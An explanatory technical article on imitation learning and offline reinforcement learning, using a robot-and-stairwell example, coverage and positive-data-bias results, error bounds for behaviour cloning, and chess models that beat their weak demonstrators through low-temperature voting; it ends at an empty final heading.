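# Imitation learning from expert and suboptimal data: when expert demonstrations are needed

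## Three assumptions about recorded behaviour

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to perform a task from recordings of a person or program performing it. Engineers use these methods when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Offline reinforcement learning, a related field, also starts from recordings, but it adds a numerical reward for each recorded step and looks for the behaviour that would collect the most total reward.

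No method can learn a task from arbitrary recordings, so each relies on some assumption about them. The most familiar is that an expert produced them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, begins its standard imitation procedure by collecting expert demonstrations. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the word "teacher", which it defines as someone who may or may not have expert knowledge. The word "expert" tends to cover several conditions that can hold or fail separately, and a small example makes them easier to distinguish.

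### A robot and a stairwell

A wheeled robot has to cross a room from a door in the west wall to a charging dock by the east wall. An open stairwell lies on the straight line between them. The robot's state is the floor square it occupies and the direction it faces. Its actions are rolling forward one square, turning left and turning right. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so in a given state the robot may turn left every time under one policy and seven times in ten under another.

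The designer sets a reward of +1 for reaching the dock, −1 for falling down the stairwell, and −0.01 for any other step, to discourage delay. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. Where runs have no fixed end, theorists usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. They judge a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. The optimal policy here takes the shortest safe route round the stairwell.

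Now suppose somebody steered the robot last month and logged each state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The log is a fixed dataset, so the learner has to produce a policy from it without driving the robot. Jiang and Xie (2025) give the practical reason for this restriction in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. When patients or students are part of the environment, an accurate simulator is hard to build, and trying out poor decisions on real people can do serious harm.

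### Copying the log and maximising reward within it

Behaviour cloning treats the log as a set of worked examples, with the state as the question and the recorded action as the answer. It ignores the rewards. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). For a robot with a few dozen states, this amounts to counting. If 80 of the 100 entries at a square show a left turn, the clone turns left there with probability 0.8.

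When the clone drives, a small error left after training can make the robot turn one square too late. It is then beside the stairwell, on a square that a careful driver never entered. The log contains nothing about what to do there, so the robot's next action is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from the recorded states. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this process, called compounding error, as a drift into increasingly unfamiliar states, where the learner's accuracy falls further. A low error rate on the recorded states therefore does not guarantee a successful crossing, as *Physical AI* points out.

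The standard remedy is DAgger (short for data aggregation), which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarises. Engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, add those answers to the data and train again. They cannot do this if they have only last month's log and no driver to ask.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards in the log to estimate the value of each action, meaning the return to expect after taking it, and then favours actions with high values. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a single decision to illustrate how a naive version of this method goes wrong. A steady action always gives a reward of 1/2. A gamble gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is only 1/4. Suppose the log holds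 a hundred trials of the steady action and one trial of the gamble, which happened to give 1. The recorded averages are then 0.5 and 1, so the naive learner picks the gamble.

Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting from each estimate a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials grows. If the penalty is one over the square root of that number, the steady action scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the gamble scores 1 − 1 = 0. In a task with many steps, the penalty also lowers the scores of actions that lead towards states the log hardly covers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the drawback that the learner avoids poorly recorded regions even where their true value is high.

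### Who drove, and what the log covers

Calling data expert-generated assumes that whoever controlled the robot followed an optimal or near-optimal policy, though the expert may still choose at random among several actions. In practice this assumption is often only roughly true. *Physical AI* warns that demonstrations may contain errors and a mixture of operator styles. A policy that imitates flawed demonstrations perfectly will also reproduce their flaws.

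Expert coverage requires that every state and action a good policy would reach has positive probability in the data, whoever produced them. Data from a crowd of novices can satisfy this if the novices occasionally drive round the stairwell correctly. Data generated by an expert satisfy it automatically, because they cover the expert's own behaviour. Expert coverage is also a weaker assumption than the older one that the data cover whatever any policy might do, a contrast that Jiang and Xie draw between single-policy and all-policy coverage.

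The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that have probability above zero, however small. Coverage in this sense is a yes-or-no matter: either the support contains what the good policy does or it does not. A learner with a finite log also needs to know how thin the coverage is, and the concentrability coefficient, C*, measures that. Rashidinejad and colleagues define it through a ratio:

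C* = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is how often the optimal policy visits state s and takes action a (with later visits discounted, as rewards are), and μ(s, a) is how often that pair appears in the data.

In an example with one state and two actions, the robot stands in front of the stairwell and can go round or go straight on. The optimal policy always goes round, so d is 1 for going round and 0 for going straight on. The ratio for going straight on is therefore zero, and C* = 1/μ(round). If 80% of the entries show the robot going round, C* is 1/0.8 = 1.25. At 20% it is 5, and at 1% it is 100. If no entries show the robot going round, C* is infinite and coverage fails.

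C* equals 1 only if every entry in the log records going round, as it would if the optimal policy had produced the log. The same holds with many states. C* = 1 requires μ to be at least as large as d at every state-action pair, and since both sum to one, they must be identical. Bad actions raise C* only by reducing the share of good actions in the log, so it doesn't matter how bad they are.

For a single decision of this kind, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall of a pessimistic learner shrinks roughly as √(C*/N), where N is the number of entries. A log with C* = 5 therefore needs about four times as many entries as a log with C* = 1.25 for the same guarantee. If a learner instead copies the most frequent recorded action, its error falls exponentially in N while C* is below 2, because the best action then makes up more than half of the log. With two actions and C*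 above 2, the bad action makes up more than half, so more data make the learner more likely to choose it.

### What positive data bias requires

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) introduced positive data bias to explain why offline reinforcement learning sometimes finds good policies even when the reward labels in its data are wrong. Loosely, data have this property if every policy that stays within the data's support over the long run and does well on the given labels also does well on the true reward. Whether data have the property depends on the set of labels considered possible. The requirement is easy to meet if the labels are correct, so the interesting case is when they can be anything.

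The recorded actions need not all be good. Suppose that 400 of 500 recorded runs end in the stairwell. Rolling over the edge is then within the support, because each of those runs includes it. But logging stopped at the bottom, so the log contains no action that begins there, and a policy that rolls over the edge leaves the support one step later. Only policies that follow the other 100 runs, which reached the dock and stayed there, can remain within the support.

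Li and colleagues tested almost exactly this case in a five-by-five grid world, with lava in place of the stairs and a key in place of the dock. Their 500 recordings were 100 identical optimal runs and 400 identical runs in which the recording stopped when the agent hit the lava. An agent that reached the key could stay there for the rest of the 20 steps. A version of behaviour cloning that takes the most frequent action in each state entered the lava, as most of the recorded runs had, and averaged a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic offline algorithm, averaged 0.92, the best return possible in this world. It achieved this with the true rewards and also when the experimenters replaced them with zeros, random numbers or their own negatives.

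When a run stops early, its final state has no recorded action, and PEVI's pessimism gives that state a value below anything a surviving run could earn. PEVI then works backwards and chooses actions that lead to recordings that last, which here are only the successful ones. Cloning looks at most one step ahead. Where the two routes split, only one run in five takes the safe turn (C* = 5 in the two-action calculation), so the majority action is the wrong one. Even a clone that drew its actions in proportion to the counts would succeed only about one time in five. With a deterministic world and only two distinct runs, the experiment isolates the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary logs have this pattern.

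Whether the property holds can depend on how runs are recorded. If the logger had kept running while the robot lay at the bottom with its wheels spinning, lying there would count as staying within the support, and training with all-zero labels would not favour the dock. A flag that marks the end of a run can cause the same problem, because it implicitly adds a state that lasts for ever. For this reason, Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from their data on simulated hopping and walking robots before training on wrong rewards.

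An agent can also survive without reaching its goal by moving back and forth on safe squares. In the grid world, the experimenters also cut off any run that failed to reach the key in time, and PEVI valued each state separately at each time step, so a slow run could not be mistaken for a successful one. Without such a time limit, a log that contains loops may cover the good route well and still lack positive bias.

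### Expert generation against positive bias

The two conditions are independent. Each combination of them can occur, with "positively biased" taken in the strong sense that the labels may be anything:

| | Positively biased | Not positively biased |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert-generated** | A deterministic optimal expert takes the same route round the stairwell every time. | An expert drives well but on rare occasions turns away from the dock and back again. |
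| **Not expert-generated** | Novices drive, and a supervisor ends each run as soon as it goes bad. | A mixed log holds good, slow and aimless runs, all of full length. |

A policy can stay within the deterministic optimal expert's data only by doing what the expert did, so the labels cannot change its behaviour. Li and colleagues prove this for data from an optimal policy. They also prove a slightly weaker version for a deterministic expert who is only close to optimal, where the possible loss is no larger than the expert's own shortfall. The argument fails for the expert with rare bad actions, because a policy could repeat the pointless turn forever without leaving the data's support, and so never arrive. A clone of that expert would make the turn only as rarely as the expert does.

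The novices show that a driver needs no skill to produce data with positive bias. The bias comes from the supervisor's rule for ending runs, provided that the rule also ends runs that make no progress. Li and colleagues argue that such rules are common where mistakes have serious consequences, as in robotics and healthcare, because people there tend to intervene before a failure or stop recording after one.

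D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, includes a public example of the mixed log. Its "medium-expert" data for the half-cheetah, a simulated runner, combine recordings of an expert policy and a middling one. Every run lasts 1,000 steps, so survival does not distinguish good running from poor running. In tests by Li and colleagues, on a scale where 100 is about expert level, the offline algorithm ATAC scored 91.5 with the true rewards, 46.4 with all rewards set to zero, and 41.0 with the rewards negated. Behaviour cloning scored 67.9. Although the data contained the expert's behaviour in every test, ATAC needed the correct rewards to come close to expert performance.

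The main theorem of Li and colleagues also assumes expert coverage, in the form of a finite C*. Under that assumption, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will come close to the optimal policy if either the labels are correct or the data are positively biased. Positive bias can therefore replace correct labels, but it does not remove the need for coverage. Suppose that every novice drove straight for the stairwell and the supervisor stopped each run at the edge. All the recordings would be safe and every bad run would have ended early, but no policy that keeps to the recorded behaviour could reach the dock.

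## An expert who occasionally takes a bad action

Suppose the robot must travel down a corridor ten squares long, with the open stairwell running alongside. At each square, an experienced driver rolls forward with probability 0.99 and steers over the edge with probability 0.01. A robot that falls stays at the bottom for the rest of the ten time steps, and the logger keeps recording. A run scores 1 if the robot reaches the far end and 0 otherwise. The result of each action is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the driver.

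The driver reaches the far end with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904. An exact copy of the driver's policy has the same 1% lapse at every square, and so the same success rate. Other ways of learning from the same log, even an unlimited one, give very different results:

| Learner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Copies the recorded frequencies | 0.904 |
| Takes the most common recorded action | 1 |
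| Pessimistic, with correct rewards | 1 |
| Only has to stay within the support, all rewards set to zero | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Only has to stay within the support, rewards negated | 0 |

The log contains the fall and everything that follows it, so a policy that steers over the edge at the first square stays within the data's support. That policy is as good as any other if all the reward labels are zero, and falling is the robot's best action if the labels are negated.

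With this expert, copying action frequencies works even though positive data bias does not hold. After defining positive bias, Li and colleagues note that imitation can do well without it when a stochastic expert takes very bad actions with small probability. The support doesn't distinguish the 1% action from the 99% action, but a clone preserves their proportions, which here carry nearly all the information about what the driver was trying to do.

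The argument does not depend on whether someone who crashes one run in ten counts as an expert, which is debatable. If the lapse rate is 0.001, the driver succeeds 99% of the time, and a learner that merely stays within the support can still score 0. Coverage is also good. The optimal policy always rolls forward at the tenth square, and the original driver does so in 0.904 of runs, so C* is 1/0.904, or about 1.11. Li and colleagues grade positive bias by ε, the largest shortfall that wrong labels can cause in a policy that meets its conditions. In the corridor ε is 1, the maximum return.

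Pessimistic algorithms used in practice are more sensitive to how often each action appears, because their penalties depend on counts. Suppose one square has 100 recorded decisions, 99 of them forward and one over the edge. The square-root penalty used earlier for the gamble is then 0.1 for rolling forward and 1 for going over. A learner with all-zero labels therefore rolls forward, and wrong labels would have to favour the fall by about 0.9 to change its choice. More data from this driver make the learner easier to mislead. With 10,000 decisions in the same proportions, the penalties shrink to 0.01 and 0.1, so labels that favour the fall by slightly more than 0.09 are enough.

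If the recording stopped at each fall, these data would have positive bias, as in the grid world with lava, but the clone would still copy the expert's 1% lapse.

Some real expert data cause a learner less trouble than the corridor data. Li and colleagues trained five offline algorithms with wrong rewards on D4RL's expert recordings of the half-cheetah, whose runs never stop early, and all five reached expert level. Near-optimal policies produced those recordings, which presumably contain few bad actions that a learner could combine into a bad run.

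### What a clone inherits from a finite log

A clone trained on a finite log has to estimate the driver's lapse rate. Suppose it keeps a separate count for each of the ten squares, and that 99 of 100 recorded runs get past the first square, 98 of those 99 get past the second, and so on. The clone gets past each square with the recorded probability, so its chance of reaching the far end is (99/100) × (98/99) × ... × (90/91). The intermediate counts cancel, leaving 90/100, which is exactly the share of recorded runs that reached the end.

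That share averages 0.904 over all the logs the driver might have produced, so the clone does as well as the driver on average. An individual clone's success rate depends on which log it was trained on. With 100 runs, the standard deviation of this rate is about 0.03. With ten runs, 37% of possible logs contain no lapse and give a clone that always succeeds. Another 39% contain one lapse and give a clone with a success rate of 0.9. The remaining logs give a rate of 0.8 or less.

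Imitation therefore "fails" in the corridor only in the sense that the clone inherits the expert's error rate, or that the log is too small to estimate that rate well. A neural network adds errors of its own when it fits the probabilities inaccurately. If it learns a lapse rate of 2% when the true rate is 1%, its success rate drops to 0.82.

Taking the most common action removes the driver's lapses only because the rarer action is a mistake. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives a counterexample from a lander flown by human pilots. In successful landings the pilots pulsed the main engine, firing it on 42.3% of steps. Their skill lay in how often they fired it. A clone that sampled its actions from the learned probabilities averaged +185.6 points over 20 test episodes. The same network averaged −190.2 when it always took the most likely action,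 because a learned firing probability of 0.55 then meant firing on every step. The lander over-thrust and drifted from the states in the demonstrations.

### How copying errors grow with the length of a task

The corridor is easier than most tasks in one respect, because a clone that copies counts can never reach a state that the log does not cover. In most tasks, chance partly determines the next state, so a clone can reach an unrecorded state even if it makes no mistakes. A network's own mistakes can also lead it to one.

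*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much expected return a clone loses relative to a deterministic expert. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and that in the states the expert visits, the clone chooses a different action with probability ε. The clone's expected return is then lower than the expert's by at most the smaller of εH² and H.

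*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal derivation. The clone makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the reward for that step and all later ones, which is H − t + 1. Multiplying this loss by its probability and summing over all steps gives an expected loss of at most εH². With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 0.055 for a task of 10 steps and 4.9 for a task of 100. The longer task has ten times as many steps at which the clone can go wrong, and its first mistake typically loses ten times as much reward.

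Rajaraman and colleagues bound ε in terms of the number of recorded runs, N, for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|. If the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state shows what the expert does there, so a clone can err only in states that no recorded run visited. A state that the expert reaches with probability p at a given step is missing from all N runs with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is large, the state is almost certainly in the log, and if p is small, the state rarely comes up. Each state therefore adds p(1 − p)^N, which is never more than 1/N, to the expected probability of reaching an unrecorded state. The total over all states is at most |S|/N, and substituting this for ε gives an expected shortfall of order |S|H²/N.

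Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In a state missing from the log, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads, so a task can be designed in which a wrong guess loses all the remaining reward. This result is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's matching example, which shows only that some learner with error rate ε can lose as much as the bound allows. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly on that example after a single recorded run.

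The worst-case result also applies to learners that can query the expert during training. So in some tasks, DAgger and similar methods cannot improve on plain cloning, even though they were designed to stop errors from compounding. But in tasks where the expert can recover from one bad action with little loss, asking it for corrections can reduce the growth in H from quadratic to linear.

Knowing the probability of each next state improves what a learner can guarantee in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues' method for this setting, MIMIC-MD, divides the recorded runs into two halves. It copies the expert in every state where the first half shows what the expert did. In the remaining states, it chooses actions so that the runs passing through them visit each state about as often as the corresponding runs in the second half. With a deterministic expert, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall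 then grows as H^1.5 instead of H², because the learner can plan a way back after it strays. The optimisation is hard to solve exactly, but an approximate solution adds no more than the approximation error to the shortfall.

Counting errors differently shows that part of the H² comes from how much there is to learn in a longer task. Suppose the learner has a list of 1,000 deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Maximum likelihood rules out any candidate that disagrees with even one recorded action. A candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere on 1% of runs remains after 1,000 recorded runs with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Even with 1,000 candidates, there is a better than 95% chance that every remaining one follows the expert exactly on about 99% of runs.

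This calculation does not depend on the length of a run. The clone loses at most about 1% of the largest possible return, so the loss grows only in proportion to H, and does not grow if the total reward has a fixed ceiling, as it does in the corridor. Rajaraman and colleagues, by contrast, allow the expert to follow a different rule at each time step. A task twice as long then has twice as many table entries to learn, and the loss again has an extra factor of H. So the quadratic growth applies most clearly where the learner cannot reuse at one step what it learned at another.

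### What randomness in the expert costs

This kind of elimination does not work when the expert's actions are partly random. A candidate with a 2% lapse rate could have produced any log the corridor driver could have, so no single run rules it out. The learner has to compare frequencies instead, and its estimates of them converge slowly.

In the corridor, bringing the clone's success rate to within one percentage point of the driver's, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 3,300 runs. Improving the precision tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs, but only ten times as much data if the expert is deterministic and there is a list of candidates.

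The number of runs needed also depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. If the driver's lapse rate is 0.1%, outcomes vary much less from run to run, and roughly 380 runs are enough for the same one-point precision. If the driver chooses at random between two equally short routes, the randomness requires no extra runs, at least for a clone that has entries for every state it reaches, because a clone that splits 60 to 40 between the routes earns the same return as a driver who splits 50 to 50.

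Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, divide experts by quality instead of by randomness. They prove that if the learned classifier has error rate ε, the performance gap between clone and expert is of order √ε for an arbitrary expert and of order ε for a near-optimal one. Leaving constants aside, a gap of 0.01 requires an error rate of 0.0001 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. They conclude that a near-optimal expert is better to copy and takes far fewer demonstrations to copy successfully. The expert's quality therefore matters in practice even when mediocre performance would be enough.

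Rajaraman and colleagues ask whether an expert who randomizes is inherently harder to imitate. The obvious extension of Ross and Bagnell's argument suggests so. It replaces the error rate with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions. If the expert tosses a fair coin between two actions in one state, 100 entries typically leave the estimated probability off by about 0.05. In general, this distance shrinks no faster than √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions, even if the task has only one state. For a deterministic expert, the error rate shrinks as 1/N.

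Yet they prove that the expected shortfall for a random expert is at most of order |S|H² log(N)/N, which is almost the same as for a deterministic one and does not depend on the number of actions. Ordinary cloning by maximum likelihood achieves this bound. The clone chooses actions in their recorded proportions in every state that appears in the log, and uniformly at random elsewhere. The proof uses a coupling, in which the expert and the clone act side by side with linked random draws. On average over possible logs, the clone loses nothing as long as it stays in recorded states, so it is enough to bound the chance that it enters an unrecorded one.

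The corridor example shows how this fits with the 3,300 runs. Clones in the corridor match the driver exactly on average, because overestimates and underestimates of the lapse rate cancel out, but an individual clone can be several points better or worse. The guarantee from Rajaraman and colleagues applies to the average over logs. Someone who has a single log and wants assurance about the clone it produces also has to account for the variance.

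### Three optimal experts on a grid

In the corridor, the random action is also the bad one. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) separates randomness from quality by comparing three optimal experts. An agent starts in the top left corner of an empty 20 by 20 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. Every shortest route takes 38 moves, 19 right and 19 down, in any order. Each expert moves right with a fixed probability and otherwise down, until it reaches the right or bottom border, where only one useful move remains. The experts differ only in that probability.

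The experimenters recorded 26 complete runs from each expert, 988 moves in all, and trained the clone on a random fraction of those moves. They tested each clone on 25 episodes and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. An episode counted as a success only if the agent arrived within 38 moves, so a single wasted move meant failure. When the clone was trained on few moves, its success rate fell as the expert became more random. When data were plentiful, the effect was not noticeable.

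The strict time limit makes the test very sensitive to wasted moves. A clone that wastes 1% of its moves succeeds in 68% of episodes, and one that wastes 5% succeeds in 14%.

Morin and colleagues ran the same test on a second method, which trains an inverse dynamics model on the same small sample to predict an action from the states before and after it. The method then uses the model to label all 988 moves and applies behavior cloning to the labeled moves. The expert's randomness affected this method much less. On this grid, the change in position fully reveals the action, however random the expert is. Morin and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to noise in what each model has to learn, and compare it to linear regression, where noisier outcomes make the estimated coefficients less certain.

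That explanation is plausible, but the experiment also changes how many different squares the expert visits. An expert who nearly always moves right follows almost the same route every time, so a tenth of the moves would still include most of the squares on that route. A more random expert spreads the same 988 moves over many more squares, so a small sample misses some of them. The border squares matter most, because a move that was fine one square earlier now runs into the wall. For an expert who tosses a fair coin, only about 5 of the 38 moves in a run are along a border, so a tenth of the data contains about 13 such moves.

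Noise in the choice between right and down would not by itself harm a clone that simply copied counts. Given one complete run from any of these experts, it would reach the corner every time, because each recorded move leads to another recorded square on a shortest route. The damage in the experiment arises when a network has to fill gaps in a thinned-out log. The second method's success fits this explanation, since it gave the clone labels for every recorded square.

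Evidence from more complex tasks also supports this, but less strongly. Morin and colleagues found that in all 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, the expert's action was harder to predict from the current state alone than from the current and next states together. The inverse dynamics method tended to have a larger advantage over cloning in games where this difference was larger. The correlation was imperfect, and the advantage was also larger in games with simple movement rules, so expert randomness is at most one of several causes.

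Data that covers more states can also help if the clone will face situations the expert never recorded. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares ordinary experts with experts who were denied part of the usual information and had to explore to make up for it. The blindfolded experts covered more of the map (an average coverage score of 0.247 against 0.137) and visited a more varied set of states. In one experiment, a robot learned to insert pegs of three or four shapes and then had to insert other shapes, up to ten in total. Clones of the blindfolded experts generalised better than clones of the fully informed ones.

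## Chess models that outplay the players they copied

The corridor clone avoided its driver's lapses by always taking the most common action. The same approach can work on recordings of many people, none of whom is an expert. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks on the chess games of weak players, and two then played better than anyone they had learned from. The researchers call it transcendence when a policy learned by imitation earns a higher average reward than its best demonstrator.

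### Training on players below a rating cap

The games came from Lichess, a free chess server that rates its players by their results. The experimenters used about a billion games played between January and October 2023 to build three training sets, each limited to players below a maximum rating, and trained one network on each. The networks, named ChessFormer, had 50 million parameters, read each game as a string of characters in standard chess notation, and learned to predict the next character. Their input included the moves and the final result, but no board, rules or player ratings.

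Each network then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels whose strength the experimenters had measured on Lichess. A network that produced no legal move in five attempts lost the game.

| Network | Highest player rating in training | Rating reached |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | 1300 | about 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | 1500 | did not exceed 1500 |

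Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, so the first network's gain is large.

Maia, an older system, showed a similar effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced it as a set of networks that predict human moves, with a separate network for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network plays the move it predicts is most likely. Maia was meant to play like a person, but *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the version trained to play at around 1100 had a Lichess rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of the game.

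Part of such a gap may come from the clock rather than from better moves, since people lose games by running out of time and a network that answers at once does not. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) reports that 24.5% of Lichess blitz games end because a player runs out of time. However, the clock cannot explain the whole ChessFormer result, because the same networks exceeded their caps only when the experimenters lowered the sampling temperature.

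### Low temperature as a vote

A network of this kind gives a probability to every possible continuation, and the temperature, τ, controls how it chooses among them. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one, which changes nothing at τ = 1. Suppose the probabilities in some position are 50% for a strong rook move, 30% for a harmless pawn move and 20% for a blunder. The rook move's probability rises to 66% at τ = 0.5 and to 99% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, the network plays it practically every time.

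The model learns these probabilities from its training data, so they roughly match the share of players who chose each move. Sampling at a very low temperature therefore works like a vote in which each recorded move counts once and the most popular move wins, even without a majority.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplest setting, the temperature has to be low for the model to outplay its demonstrators. Every demonstrator in this setting is equally likely to have supplied the action in any given state, so a perfect clone at τ = 1 earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's reward. A vote among the demonstrators can do better. If every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six bad ones, the best move gets 40% of the votes and each bad move gets 10%, so the vote always selects the best move.

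Voting also works when each demonstrator is competent in only a few situations. Suppose ten specialists each play perfectly in their own tenth of the positions and at random in the rest, with 30 legal moves to choose from. In any position, one specialist plays the best move deliberately and the other nine each have a one in 30 chance of picking it, so it gets 13% of the votes on average. Every other move gets 3%. Zhang and colleagues prove this result in general, and also for a single demonstrator who plays optimally apart from random slips, as the corridor driver did.

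To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate the moves in 100 games by ChessFormer 1000. At a temperature of τ = 0.001, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, against 22.6% at τ = 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This unevenness fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

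Calling this a vote simplifies what the network does in two ways. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so the network has no recorded votes to count and must infer from similar positions what such players would do. ChessFormer also picks its move one character at a time. Suppose 35% of players choose e4, 25% choose d4, 21% choose Nf3 and 19% choose Nc3. The most likely first character is N, at 40%, so the network plays Nf3, although far more players chose e4.

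### Why the 1500 network did not improve on its players

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, so voting can remove the errors. The comparison does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000, because the stronger players know things that the weaker ones do not.

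As a check, they sampled a million games from each training set and measured how evenly the players' choices were spread in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. The spread was widest in the set capped at 1000 and narrowest in the set capped at 1500, which is consistent with their explanation. But the comparison covers only three training sets, and positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endgames.

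They also ran a simulation to control diversity directly. Five artificial labellers each used a randomly distorted version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best labeller when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But large distortions also make each labeller worse, so this test does not show whether the model won because the labellers were more diverse or because they left more room for improvement.

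Another possible explanation for the chess results is that a network of this size cannot play much above 1500 without seeing the board, since both of the networks that improved ended up at around that rating. Training a network of the same size on players rated up to 2000 would help to decide between the two explanations. If it played well above 1500, network size could not have held ChessFormer 1500 back.

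The quality of the players still matters with voting. Badanin's chess network, which has 210 million parameters, learned from players rated 1800 or higher and always plays its most likely legal move. Its rating was 1837, and further training on games by players rated 2200 or higher raised this to 1890. The second version also had more training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Badanin measured the network's ratings on Stockfish's scale, which differs from the Lichess scale used for the players, so the ratings do not show whether either version outplayed the players it learned from.

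### How many votes a single decision needs

For one repeated decision, a C* below 2 means that the best action has a majority in the data. A learner that picks the most frequent action can then go wrong only if, by bad luck, the best action fills no more than half of the N entries in the log. Rashidinejad and colleagues bound this probability as follows:

probability of error ≤ exp(−N × D), where D = ½ ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))] and p = 1/C*

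D is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a fair coin with a coin that lands on the best action with probability p.

If C* = 1.25, the best action has probability 0.8 and D is about 0.223. With 50 entries, the exponent is about −11.2, so the bound is about 1.4 in 100,000. The exact probability is about 2 in a million. Each further entry multiplies the bound by 0.8. The learner achieves this without using any rewards.

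The guarantee weakens quickly as C* approaches 2. At C* = 1.9 the best action has a share of 52.6%, D is only about 0.0014, and the learner needs roughly 8,000 entries for the same bound.

When C* is 2 or more, a learner that only counts actions is not guaranteed to find the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues show this with two problems that produce the same action counts. Suppose C* = 4, and action A makes up three quarters of the log and action B one quarter. A has an average reward of 0.5 in both problems, while B averages 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The best action is therefore A in the first problem and B in the second, but the learner can only tell the two problems apart by using the rewards.

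### Adding rewards and a penalty

The method that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse for this case is the lower-confidence-bound rule, a precise form of the pessimism described earlier. For each action that appears n times in the log, the learner computes

score = average recorded reward − √(ln(2|A|/δ) / (2n))

and picks the action with the highest score. Here |A| is the number of actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner chooses δ, which limits the chance that any average is off by more than its penalty. An action that never appears gets a score of −1.

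If every average is accurate to within its penalty, the chosen action's true value is at least its score. That score is at least the best action's score, which is at most twice that action's penalty below its true value. The best action appears at least about N/C* times, which gives the √(C*/N) rate mentioned earlier, apart from a logarithmic factor. With two actions, C* = 4, δ = 0.01 and 10,000 entries, the learner loses less than 0.1 with at least 98% probability. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when C* is 2 or more, no method can improve on the √(C*/N) rate in the worst case.

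Below 2, the rule can be much slower than simple counting. Its behaviour depends on the size of the penalty, √(L/n). When L is very large, the penalties outweigh the rewards and the rule picks the most frequent action. When L is near zero, it picks the action with the highest recorded average, even if that average comes from very few trials.

No choice of L is best for every C*. In one problem with C* = 1.5, the expected loss is at least of order e^(−32L) times a factor that shrinks only as a power of N, so L would have to grow in proportion to N to match the exponential rate of counting. But with that choice of L, the loss in another problem with C* = 6 would never shrink, because it is at least of order √(L/N). A learner that does not know whether the best action has a majority must therefore accept a slower rate in one of the two cases.

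This conflict disappears when there are two or more states, even if each run still consists of one decision. Counting can then fail with a C* below 2, because C* no longer guarantees that the best action has a majority in each state. Suppose C* is again 1.25, and the learner will face state X 24% of the time and state Y the rest. In the log, the best action in X makes up 19.2% of all entries, a useless action in X makes up 20%, and the best action in Y makes up 60.8%. The ratio that defines C* is 1.25 for both best actions. But in X the useless action is more common than the best one, so a learner that counts goes wrong in 24% of cases, however much data it has.

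With S states, the lower-confidence-bound rule does achieve the best possible rate for every C*, up to logarithmic factors. That rate is √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N. The second term reflects the chance that the best action in some state never appears in the log. This chance falls only in proportion to 1/N, so no method can match the exponential rate that counting achieved with one state.

A model can outplay the players it copied only if they choose the strong move more often than any other move in the positions that decide games. A high overall share of strong moves doesn't guarantee this, because chess has an enormous number of positions.

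### Errors that demonstrators share

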